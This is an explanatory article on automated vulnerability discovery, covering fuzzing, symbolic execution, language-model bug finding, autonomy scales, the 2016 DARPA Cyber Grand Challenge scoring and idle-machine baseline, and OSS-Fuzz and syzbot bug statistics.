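# What a decade of automated vulnerability discovery teaches about measuring AI cyber autonomy

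## How software flaws are found automatically, and what autonomy means

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of computer programs to search other programs for security flaws. Researchers proposed one of the main methods in the 1970s and another in 1990, and language models have also been used since about 2024. Some recent systems also prove that a flaw is real, write a fix and test it, which specialists used to do.

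### Basic terms

A library's membership program might set aside 20 characters of memory for each borrower's name and store the borrower's loan limit right after it. If the programmer forgot to check the name's length and somebody types 50 characters, the program writes the last 30 over the loan limit and whatever is stored after it.

The missing check is a bug, a mistake in a program. It is also a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not, because anyone who fills in the form can control what gets written over the loan limit. A misspelt label on the same form would be a bug but not a vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's makers do not know about it. A proof of vulnerability is an input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, such as a 50-character name that crashes the program. An exploit uses the flaw to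 the attacker's advantage, for instance through a name whose last characters set the loan limit to 999. A patch is a code change that removes the flaw, here a line that rejects names over 20 characters.

Patches can go wrong in less obvious ways than proofs can. A line that rejects only that one 50-character name would defeat the proof but leave the flaw in place, while one that rejects every name over five characters would remove the flaw but lock out most of the borrowers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, therefore counts a patch as correct only if it removes the cause without breaking the software. Stopping the proof and passing the project's own tests are necessary but not enough. People also write faulty patches. In earlier research cited in the review, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the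 vulnerability.

### Three ways of finding flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. The name comes from a 1990 program that fed streams of random characters to other software. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) describe the modern version as a loop in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*. The fuzzer takes a seed, usually a well-formed example of the program's expected input, alters it and runs the program on the result. A check called the bug oracle determines whether the run broke a security rule; the simplest oracle detects only crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each run reached, and keep the inputs that reached new parts as seeds for later rounds. To test the library's form, a fuzzer would need a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. It would soon try a name longer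 than 20 characters, but it cannot find flaws in code that the harness never reaches.

Guessing works badly when a flaw needs one exact value. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and fails only if a is not zero, b is zero, and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0. Each number has 2^32 possible values, so a fuzzer has 2^64 pairs to guess from. Symbolic execution works out which inputs reach a given part of a program. It treats a and b as unknowns, splits into two cases at every branch in the code, and records the condition for each. When a case reaches the failure, a solver (a program that finds values to satisfy a set of formulas) uses the recorded conditions to find a = 2, b = 0. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from the security company ForAllSecure, a speaker compared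 fuzzing to quick random guessing and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

Symbolic execution is limited by the number of paths through a program. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce more than a million paths, and loops add more, so Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Better solvers have made the method practical, according to the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), though managing the complexity remains the main problem. A common compromise is to run the program on ordinary inputs and use the solver only to steer it down branches it has not yet taken. This can be effective. Baldoni and colleagues report that Microsoft's symbolic tools accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing discovered during the development of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed these bugs.

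Language models look for flaws by reading the code. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.6 looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had addressed, spots patterns that tend to cause problems, and follows a piece of logic closely enough to predict which input would break it. A model could find that the library's program copies a name without checking its length, and it would not need to run the program to do so. Suspected bugs may not be real, and maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide which fixes go in, have received many invalid reports. The better systems therefore test the bugs they suspect. The internet company Cloudflare describes a loop in which Anthropic's later model Mythos Preview writes code that should trigger the suspected bug and runs it in a scratch environment. If the program does not behave as predicted, the model uses the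 failure to revise its hypothesis and tries again.

### The stages of security work

Finding a software flaw is one of several jobs involved in dealing with it. DARPA's *CGC*, which explains why the US defence research agency set up a tournament for automated systems, described the whole process of finding and countering bugs as "still effectively artisanal". The work divides into eight stages, and until recently a person was involved in each.

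| Stage | Who traditionally does it | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Security researcher | Decides which software deserves the effort, given who relies on it and how exposed it is |
| Prepare it | Researcher or maintainer | Gets the program to build and run in a test setting, writes the harness, collects starting inputs |
| Find | Researcher | Reads code, runs tools and follows up anything suspicious |
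| Prove | Researcher | Builds an input that triggers the flaw |
| Triage | Maintainer or vendor's analyst | Sorts reports into real and false, new and duplicate, urgent and minor |
| Patch | Maintainer or vendor | Works out the cause and changes the code |
| Check the patch | Maintainer, sometimes with the reporter | Reruns the proof and the tests, and judges whether the cause is gone |
| Deploy | Maintainer, then whoever operates the software | Releases the new version and installs it |

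Other lists divide the work slightly differently. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, treats reporting and public announcement as separate phases and includes proof in discovery and validation. Lbath and colleagues describe the custom for reporting, in which the finder keeps the details private for a set time, often 90 days, so that the maintainer can publish a fix first.

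Two of the stages, preparation and deployment, are easy to overlook. A fuzzer's results depend heavily on preparation. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, a guide for projects that want to join the company's fuzzing service, describes the effect of good starting inputs on fuzzing efficiency as "huge". A person who collects those inputs therefore contributes to the flaws the fuzzer later finds. Deployment comes at the end and is slow. Research that Lbath and colleagues cite found that companies can take over six months to patch client software on 90% of their machines, and each machine remains vulnerable until it is patched.

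### What "autonomous" means

In automated vulnerability discovery, a system is autonomous in the stages it completes without human involvement. A claim that a system is "fully autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it lists those stages.

An early case from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, shows how the list works. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reports that a fuzzer found a memory error in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, a few hours after a change to the library's code. The service notified the maintainer, who fixed the error, and then confirmed the fix, all within a day. The system was autonomous at finding the flaw, proving it by building an input that triggered it, and checking the fix. People handled the other stages. They had picked FreeType, and Google's *Architecture*, which describes the service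 in general, says that a maintainer or volunteer writes the harness, sets up the build and later writes the fix.

The same exercise helps with claims about language models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code with standard tools and no specific instructions. A member of Anthropic's team or an outside security researcher validated each one. The search was therefore autonomous in a fairly strong sense, but validating the results still took people a lot of work.

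An alternative is to give a whole system one grade. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes six levels, from no tools to full autonomy, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. A single grade is convenient, and it separates a scanner that follows fixed patterns from an agent that adjusts its approach. But most fuzzers find flaws unaided and cannot patch them, and no single level describes that combination well.

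Lbath and colleagues keep a six-step scale but apply it separately to four tasks: discovering a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. At level A2, the system carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3, it plans and runs the task, though a person still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without intervention, and at A5, it chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods. Much of the difference between A3 and A5 is in who chooses and prepares the target.

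Their scale is more generous than a list of stages in one respect, because a person who checks the results afterwards does not lower a system's level. They use that check to measure correctness. This is reasonable for rating a system at one task but less helpful for working out how much labour remains, because a check that every report must pass before anyone can act on it is a stage of the work. Under the stage definition, a system with such a check is autonomous at finding flaws and dependent on people for triage.

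Autonomy is also separate from quality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it does on benchmarks. A script that filed a vulnerability report against every line of a program would need no human help, but its reports would be useless. Lbath and colleagues guard against this by crediting a system with a level of autonomy only when most of its results prove valid.

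Researchers still disagree about how much of the process runs without people. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, write that existing approaches still depend on human intervention throughout discovery. Some of this disagreement probably arises because Lbath and colleagues rate the best demonstration of each task on a given target, while Bajaj and colleagues describe typical methods in order to argue for using agents.

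### Two kinds of evaluation

A component evaluation tests one skill or stage and supplies the rest. To test patching, for example, an evaluator gives the system known vulnerabilities with their proofs and counts how many of its fixes are correct. An end-to-end evaluation requires the system to carry out every stage itself. For patching, the evaluator gives it the software and counts correct fixes for flaws that nobody pointed out. The starting point and outcome vary between evaluations, so the term "end-to-end" also needs a list of stages.

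A system's success rate on individual stages can be very different from its success rate on the whole task. If a system completes each of five stages 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Real failures are not independent, so the actual rate can be higher or lower than this estimate. A flaw that is hard to find may be trivial to fix, and a system can sometimes skip a stage, such as by patching a suspected flaw without proving it exists.

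Component tests are cheaper than end-to-end tests, and developers can see from a low score what to work on. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), whose team won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, report both component benchmarks and end-to-end performance for their own system in *ATLANTIS*. Component tests cannot detect problems between the stages, however. In *SoK*, a study of the same contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the systems' stability over days of unattended running explained most of the gap in scores. A system with no person there to restart it has to be able to keep running, even if crashes and full disks have little to do with skill in security.

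Both kinds of test need a right answer to score against, and real software does not come with one. An evaluator can check whether the flaws a system reports are real, but cannot know how many it missed. Organisers therefore often plant known flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in the software. Lbath and colleagues treat results on planted flaws as supporting evidence only, and point out that benchmark scores do not establish how much of the work a person did.

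Tests of language models have added some terms of their own. Capture the flag is a security contest or test task that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which evaluators can test multi-step attacks. The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A cyber reasoning system, a term from the DARPA contests, finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities with no human help during the run, though people may have done a great deal of work beforehand.

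Ten years of results bear on whether evaluations of AI should test single skills or whole pipelines that run without people. They also bear on whether taking people out of security work speeds up the whole process or causes unfinished jobs to pile up at the stages that still need a person.

### A short timeline

- 2016: On 4 August seven cyber reasoning systems played the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament for machines alone. On 1 December Google announced OSS-Fuzz.
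- 2023 to 2025: DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built cyber reasoning systems around language models and turned them on real open-source projects. In the middle of this period, Google Project Zero (2024) announced the first real-world vulnerability from its language-model agent Big Sleep, a memory error in the database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it on the day they received the report.
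- 2026: Language models began to find flaws at scale. After the 500 zero-days from Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. Anthropic first released that model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. New entries in the CVE list, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, by the count of Lbath and colleagues. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most entries name no tool at all, so the models' share of the increase is unknown.

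## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a tournament for cyber reasoning systems, which had to work without human help on software that was new to them. DARPA launched it in 2013 and held the qualifier in June 2015 and the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. It also published data from every round of the final, so outsiders could interpret the scores.

### The qualifier

More than 100 teams registered, and 28 reached the qualifier. Each team's system had 24 hours to work on the same 131 programs, each with at least one synthetic vulnerability. For each program, a system submitted a patched version and, if it could, an input that crashed the original. The organisers ran their own proofs of vulnerability against the patched version, and a patch that stopped none of them scored zero. A working crash input doubled the score, and a patched program lost points if it ran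 slowly or was missing features. Together the teams found flaws in 99 of the programs. The top seven teams went on to the final.

Slow patches sharply lowered one strong team's score. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's system found 65 flaws, the second-highest number, and patched 94 programs. By the company's own measurements, the system had earned 106 points, enough for second place overall, but its official score of 21.36 put it ninth. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a system to them. The company's tests had put the extra processor time at 33% for its slowest patching method, but DARPA measured a median of 76%. An evaluation of bug finding alone would have missed this problem.

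### An operating system built for the contest

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the tournament. An ordinary operating system provides programs with hundreds of services, such as opening a file or starting another program. DECREE had no file storage and provided only seven services: stopping the program, sending data, receiving data, waiting for data, claiming memory, releasing memory and getting a random number.

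A tool that analyses a program has to model every service the program might use, so the short list saved the teams much work. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the third-placed team's account, says that many members considered DECREE the biggest factor in making the contest possible. On ForAllSecure's podcast, a member of the winning team recalls that using a new system also kept competitors from simply bringing a finished tool. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, from one of the builders of the second-placed system, adds that the seven services made the contest's systems useless if they escaped.

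DECREE left out most of what surrounds real software. After the contest, Team Shellphish's system could handle Linux programs only if they used very few of Linux's services. The contest programs were also tiny. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' article on the scoring, explains that the programs used so little memory that a small increase could wipe out a program's score. The organisers padded each program with an embedded document and a pointless calculation to make the measurements less sensitive. Teams could strip out the padding and use the space and time saved to add general protections with little net overhead.

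DARPA also did the first two stages for the competitors, choosing the targets and preparing them. Every program arrived ready to run, and the teams knew that it contained a flaw. The programs' developers supplied generators that could produce millions of sample interactions, and GrammaTech's team used the resulting traffic as starting inputs for its fuzzer. The systems worked autonomously from finding flaws to deployment. That is still an unusually wide range of stages, since few tests require a system to decide whether to install its own patch.

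Some of the technology did work on ordinary software. David Brumley, who heads ForAllSecure, describes a separate study in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). His team's system, Mayhem, spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs. That study tested whether the system could find and prove bugs, but not whether it could keep a service running while installing patches. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which Zhang and colleagues call a spiritual successor, used real open-source projects instead of the custom programs.

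### Scoring the final

The final ran for 96 rounds over just over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The seven machines had no network link to the outside, so a robotic arm carried disks of game data across the gap. DARPA rotated 82 programs through the game, usually with 15 being scored at a time. Each machine defended its own copy of every program. It could send the referee patched versions, along with proofs of vulnerability to run against the six opponents' copies. The referee showed every patch to all the teams, so a team could not rely on secrecy to protect a weak one.

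For each program in each round, a machine received

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for keeping the program's features and one for speed and memory use. An increase of up to 5% in running time or memory cost nothing.
- Security was 2 if no opponent proved a vulnerability in the machine's copy that round, and 1 if any opponent did.
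- Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of opponents whose copies the machine proved vulnerable.

A machine could therefore earn at most 400 points from one program in one round. If it left the original program in place and attacked nobody, it earned 200, or 100 if an opponent broke in.

Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and the machine scored nothing for it in that round. Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds and the machine has no proof to use against anyone else's copy. The formula gives these totals:

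| What the machine does | What happens | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the flaw | No opponent breaks in | 2,000 |
| Installs a perfect patch | One round offline, no break-ins | 1,800 |
| Leaves the flaw | An opponent breaks in every round | 1,000 |
| Installs a patch that halves availability | One round offline, no break-ins | 900 |

A team lost 100 points for each round in which it was successfully attacked and 200 at once for a patch, so even a perfect patch had to prevent two rounds of attacks to make up for the lost points. A slow patch could lose a team more points than an opponent's attacks. Price and colleagues wanted the rules to reflect real services, where downtime is expensive and people reject security measures that slow things down. Brumley writes that if a patch added 5% overhead to a program, his team might leave the flawed original in place unless somebody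 seemed to be attacking it. Computerworld reported that a patch from Rubeus, the defence company Raytheon's system, apparently used so much processor time that the machine's other services slowed down. Rubeus later withdrew the patch and left the flaw open.

The best patching strategy depended on how often opponents would attack, and they attacked less than many teams expected. Price and colleagues report that competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 programs. They conclude that a machine would have scored best by patching a program only after an opponent broke into it. This was hard because the game data did not reliably show when a break-in had happened.

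### What a machine would have scored by doing nothing

The blogger fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's data to calculate what an idle machine would have scored. For each program in each round, the idle machine got 100 points if any competitor had proved a vulnerability in any opponent's copy, and 200 otherwise. Its total was 258,500. The ceiling, at 400 points per program per round, was 568,800.

| System | Team | Final score | Difference from doing nothing | Programs it broke into | Programs on which opponents broke in |
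|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | +11,542 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | +3,536 | 4 | 14 |
| *Idle machine* | *none* | *258,500* | *0* | *0* | *20 (assumed)* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | −6,741 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | −10,966 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | −12,063 | 2 | 18 |
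| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | −22,252 | 6 | 17 |

A machine that did nothing would have finished third, ahead of five of the seven finalists. DARPA (2016) paid $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third.

The two totals also imply that successful attacks were rare. At 400 points each, a ceiling of 568,800 means the final had 1,422 chances to score, counting each program once per round. An idle machine that nobody attacked would have earned 284,400. The real figure is 25,900 lower, so a competitor broke into a copy of the program on only 259 of those occasions, or 18%.

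Fuzyll could not audit all of the organisers' round-by-round scores, so the analysis assumes they are correct. Fuzyll also warns that the analysis may overstate the idle score. If a machine submitted a proof after every opponent had patched, the proof would have failed and gone uncounted, even though it would have worked against a machine that never patched.

Team Shellphish's own estimate addresses part of that second problem. The team assumed that once anyone had broken into a program, the idle machine would suffer a break-in every round until the program left play. With that assumption, the idle machine's score fell to 255,678, still enough for third. The team also thought that few proofs had gone unused because of patches, since Mayhem, for example, had patched only ten programs.

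The idle machine's third place is less certain than the approximate size of its score. Both estimates leave the other machines' scores unchanged, although an opponent that never patched would have been an easier target and would have earned its attackers some extra points. They also assume that an untouched program would have had perfect availability, but DARPA's measurements varied. In the first round of each program's life, before anyone could patch, all the machines should have received identical availability scores. Team Shellphish found that the averages for those rounds ranged from about 0.9825, for its own machine, Mechanical Phish, to 0.9985. With an availability of 0.9825 throughout, an idle machine would have scored about 254,000 and finished just behind Mechanical Phish, still ahead of four systems that had taken teams months or years to build.

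### How Mechanical Phish lost points by patching

Mechanical Phish broke into more programs than any other system and had the fewest of its own broken into. It still finished below a machine that did nothing, mainly because it patched too much.

Team Shellphish had assumed that competitors would break into about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that systems had crashed in the qualifier. Patching everything made sense on that assumption, so Mechanical Phish did so. The true share was 24%, and the team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points just from rounds when programs were offline for patching. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs, then withdrew ten patches because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In tests before the final, fewer than 2% of patches had caused such problems, and the team had stopped checking them for speed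 and lost features.

The team recalculated its score under other strategies. If Mechanical Phish had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each program only after attacking it, it would have scored 271,506 and won. These replays assume that opponents would have behaved the same way, and every other team could find similar missed chances. They are still good evidence that the timing of patches mattered more to the result than their quality.

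Mechanical Phish also had losses between other stages. It found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working proofs for only 15. A stray line of code had disabled part of the attack system for programs made of several pieces, and scheduling faults that the team never identified seem to explain the rest of the shortfall. The team had put off connecting the system's components until the last minute.

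Xandra earned its score in nearly the opposite way. *Xandra*, its builders' paper, reports that the system ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation. It broke into only four programs, but GrammaTech says it did so very quickly and could then collect points round after round.

### Mayhem's stall

Mayhem stopped submitting patches and proofs partway through the final. Its team noticed because the system was supposed to send some network traffic every round, even when it had no working proof, and it had stopped sending any. The machine was still drawing power, so it was evidently running. The team asked DARPA for a reboot. The organisers paused the game, found no fault in the hardware or their own infrastructure, and refused. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, explained on the podcast that full autonomy ruled out any rescue, and that "sometimes that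 means autonomous systems fail".

The team never found the cause. Its best guess, based on DARPA officials' statement that Mayhem was submitting updates for rounds that had already ended, is that data arrived faster than the machine could process it and a backlog built up. The team had kept few logs because it expected to run the system in competition only once, and it had never rehearsed for anything like nine hours. Team Shellphish recalls that DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, and that several machines showed signs of overload during the final. Wiens (2017), who helped analyse the final, writes in his message *DARPA CGC Recap* that other teams he spoke to also couldn't explain what their machines had done, either because they lacked logs or because the systems were too complicated to trace.

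Mayhem won even though it was idle in rounds 71 to 94. Its score for those 24 rounds exactly equals fuzyll's idle score, which suggests that fuzyll's method is sound. By then Mayhem no longer needed to do anything to win. The round-by-round figures show it about 11,900 points ahead of the idle score after round 37, and it never beat the idle score in any later round. Nearly all of that lead came from rounds 7 to 26, when Mayhem earned 60,952 points, 23% more than the 49,500 it would have earned by doing nothing.

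The scoring rules then helped Mayhem keep its lead. An idle machine still earned 200 points for each program that nobody attacked, while its rivals kept losing points for patching. Alex Rebert, who led the team, adds that there were fewer attacks to defend against once Mayhem stopped launching its own. Mayhem would probably have lost the contest with the same fault if idle machines had earned no points.

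### Fuzzing and symbolic execution together

Mayhem searched for flaws with both of the older methods, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Brumley reports that fuzzing found 67% of its bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. Each bug counts toward the method that made the final discovery, but symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. Brumley's team first looked for the best single technique and concluded that this was a mistake, because techniques that pass results to one another find far more.

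Other teams built similar systems. Trail of Bits logged where its crashes came from. In a typical case, the fuzzer started with recorded traffic, symbolic execution continued from the fuzzer's results, and the fuzzer then produced the crash. GrammaTech's team paired a fast fuzzer with a slower symbolic tool and filtered the inputs so that the slower tool processed only new ones.

The 67–33 split is weak evidence for combining methods, though the case for combining them is plausible. Nobody reports running Mayhem on the same programs without symbolic execution, so it is unclear how many of those bugs the fuzzer would have found alone. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Manouchehri, 2017), the security researcher Dave Aitel asked whether adding a solver to a fuzzer made it 10% better or 1% better, and whether the final scores were "essentially noise" for people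 who cared about finding bugs. Outsiders could not fully settle such questions because DARPA had not released the code that measured performance.

### Proof of principle and the missing baseline

DARPA considered the contest a success. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called it "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible, and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was also a limited demonstration. The results support the claim that such defence was possible. Seven systems found flaws and installed patches for hours without human intervention. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes a summary by the organiser Chris Eagle, who says that in at least five of the 20 programs the machines also found vulnerabilities that nobody had intended to put there.

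The same summary suggests how limited the machines were. Most of the flaws they proved were stack overflows, memory errors like the overlong name in the library's form. All 82 programs contained a planted flaw, but in 62 of them no machine proved any vulnerability. Fuzyll took the idle score as a sign that such systems had far to go before they made the world safer.

These two readings are compatible. The final showed that machines could do the work alone, but not that the work was worth doing for most of them. Mayhem's 20 good rounds are the best evidence that an autonomous system could add substantial value, and a ranking by final score does not show them.

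The organisers knew that the rules rewarded inactivity. Price and colleagues explain that an unchanged program scored zero in the qualifier, because the organisers attacked every entry with proofs they knew would work. In the final they relied on the competitors' attacks, since their own proofs would probably have stopped working once the machines began patching. They now suggest that using their own proofs in the final too might have encouraged more defence and shown more clearly how well the systems could patch. Fuzyll defends the design, arguing that it favoured machines that could both prove and patch a flaw, and that the idle machine's high rank reflected the difficulty of the task.

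Whichever view is right, an end-to-end score needs a do-nothing baseline beside it. Mayhem earned 47% of the theoretical ceiling, but an idle machine would have earned 45%. Mayhem covered 3.7% of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling and Xandra covered 1.1%, while the other five machines scored below the baseline. The ceiling is a harsh standard. A proof took effect only in the round after a machine submitted it, so no machine could score 400 in a program's first round. The baseline doesn't have this problem, and it is easy to calculate.

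A defender's score in a contest like this depends partly on its opponents, so the do-nothing baseline also has to come from the same contest as the scores. Doing nothing worked well in 2016 because the attackers were weak. If a competitor had broken into every program in every round, the idle machine would have earned 142,200 points instead of 258,500, and the same patches would have looked far more valuable.

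A baseline shows that a system added little, but explaining why requires results for each stage. Mechanical Phish's total score was lower than that of a machine that was never switched on. But the counts of break-ins show that it was among the best at both attack and defence, and that its main fault was a rule its builders had written about when to install a patch.

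## Ten years of continuous fuzzing

The Cyber Grand Challenge lasted a day and used programs written only for the contest. Since 2016, automated discovery has also run continuously on software that people use, mainly through Google's OSS-Fuzz, for open-source projects, and syzbot, for the Linux kernel. Both keep public records of the bugs they find, so researchers can measure how long each flaw lasted and how quickly developers fixed it.

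### Crashes, bugs and exploits

The number of findings from a search depends heavily on what counts as a finding. Mayhem's study covered all 37,391 Linux programs available in Debian, a free operating system. Brumley reports 2.6 million crashes, 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits that opened a shell, a command line from which an attacker can control the machine.

| Unit | Number | Share of the previous row | Reported cost of each |
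|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2,600,000 | – | – |
| Bug | 13,875 | 0.53%, or one per 187 crashes | $0.28 |
| Working exploit | 250 | 1.8%, or one per 56 bugs | $21 |

There are far more crashes than bugs because one bug can crash a program on thousands of different inputs, so the number of crashes mostly reflects how often the search ran into the same flaws. The drop from bugs to exploits is harder to interpret. The other 13,625 bugs are real, and a person, or a tool given more than five minutes per program, might be able to exploit some of them, so 250 is a minimum for the number of exploitable bugs. Still, reporting this run's crashes instead of its exploits would give a number 10,400 times as large.

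The two prices can't both come from dividing the same total cost, since 13,875 bugs at 28 cents each come to about $3,900 and 250 exploits at $21 each come to $5,250. Both prices cover only the analysis, not the work of reporting a bug to its maintainers or fixing it, and Brumley doesn't say how many bugs were fixed. The records of OSS-Fuzz and syzbot do cover reporting and fixing.

### How OSS-Fuzz divides the work

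Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe what happens once a project's developers have supplied the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz keeps compiling the latest code and passes it to ClusterFuzz, the Google system that runs the fuzzers. When an input causes a crash, ClusterFuzz:

- checks whether the crash matches a bug it already knows;
- cuts the input down to a small version that still triggers the crash;
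- narrows down the range of code changes in which the bug appeared;
- files a private report, with the input attached.

It then reruns the input periodically and marks the bug as fixed once the input no longer causes a crash. The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

The developers also have to keep the builds working. About 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, according to a study cited in *Raise or Check?* (2026). The service can't test the new code until somebody repairs the failed build.

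OSS-Fuzz has grown a great deal, as the table below shows. The first row is from *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017), a Google progress report. The second is from Google's summary, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, and the third is from *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 |
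| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | over 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact count of 1,288 projects that the service had fuzzed by January 2025.

About a quarter of the bugs in these totals count as vulnerabilities. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found a slightly lower share, 21%, in the reports it collected. OSS-Fuzz assigns the security label itself, so the label does not mean anyone has built an exploit.

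Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 bugs from 316 projects by the harm they could do. Just over half (52%) mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Another 23% pointed to faulty logic, such as a number too large for its allotted space. About 14% could let a program read memory it should not, which might leak private data. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. These can let an attacker run code.

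Ding and Le Goues could trace only 98 of the 23,907 bugs (0.4%) to an entry in the CVE list. They consider this a failure of reporting, because OSS-Fuzz had found thousands of severe bugs and maintainers may not know how to request an entry or want to go through the process. The CVE list is therefore a bad measure of what fuzzers find, and security tools that rely on it will miss most of these bugs.

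### How long the bugs last

Two studies of OSS-Fuzz seem to conflict on how quickly it finds bugs. Ding and Le Goues measured a median of 5 days from a bug's appearance to its detection, while Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days from a bug's appearance to its fix.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each study dates the start of a bug. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's record of when the crash first appeared, which does not go back further than the service's own history. Keller and colleagues searched each project's code history for the change that introduced the flaw. They dated 8,114 bugs this way, and 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. Under this method, a ten-year-old bug counts as ten years old even if a fuzzer finds it on its first day.

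Results from individual sessions support this explanation. Shirai and colleagues examined 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The rate was 20% in the second session and fell below 5% by the 26th, after which it stayed around 2.2%. At that rate, about one session in 46 finds a new bug, or roughly eight a year for a project that runs one session a day. The service therefore clears a backlog of bugs first and then catches new mistakes at a low rate.

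Developers usually fix bugs quickly. Keller and colleagues found a median of 2 days from detection to the code change that fixed the bug, and about three quarters of the changes came within a week. Ding and Le Goues measured the time until ClusterFuzz confirmed the fix, and found a median of 5.3 days. They also found that developers met the 90-day deadline for 90% of the bugs they fixed.

These medians leave out bugs that nobody fixed. In Ding and Le Goues' data, 22% of the bugs had no confirmed fix, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. The share seems to have stayed about the same since. Of the 72,660 reports that Shirai and colleagues collected, 23% were not marked "fixed", though some of those could not be reproduced.

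About 13% of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues' data were flaky, meaning that the same input did not crash the program every time. Developers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), a Google announcement, credits OSS-Fuzz with a near-zero false positive rate. That is believable for crashes that repeat reliably. Reports of flaky bugs lack what makes a fuzzer's reports so useful, an input that reliably reproduces the crash, and Ding and Le Goues suspect that some of these bugs are not faults in the software.

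### Reports and fixes in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and other programs use it through requests known as system calls. Google's fuzzer syzkaller, which appeared in 2015, tests a kernel by generating sequences of these calls. Syzbot has run syzkaller continuously since 2017. It builds the latest kernels, sorts the crashes, tries to produce a reproducer (a small program that repeats the crash) and emails the developers responsible. By 2023 it was fuzzing Linux on about 150 to 200 virtual machines, according to a talk by one of its engineers (Nogikh, *Syzbot*, 2023). People still write descriptions of the system calls, which serve much the same purpose as harnesses.

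The number of open reports has grown:

- In June 2019 there were about 500, by the count of the kernel developer Biggers (2019), in *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*.
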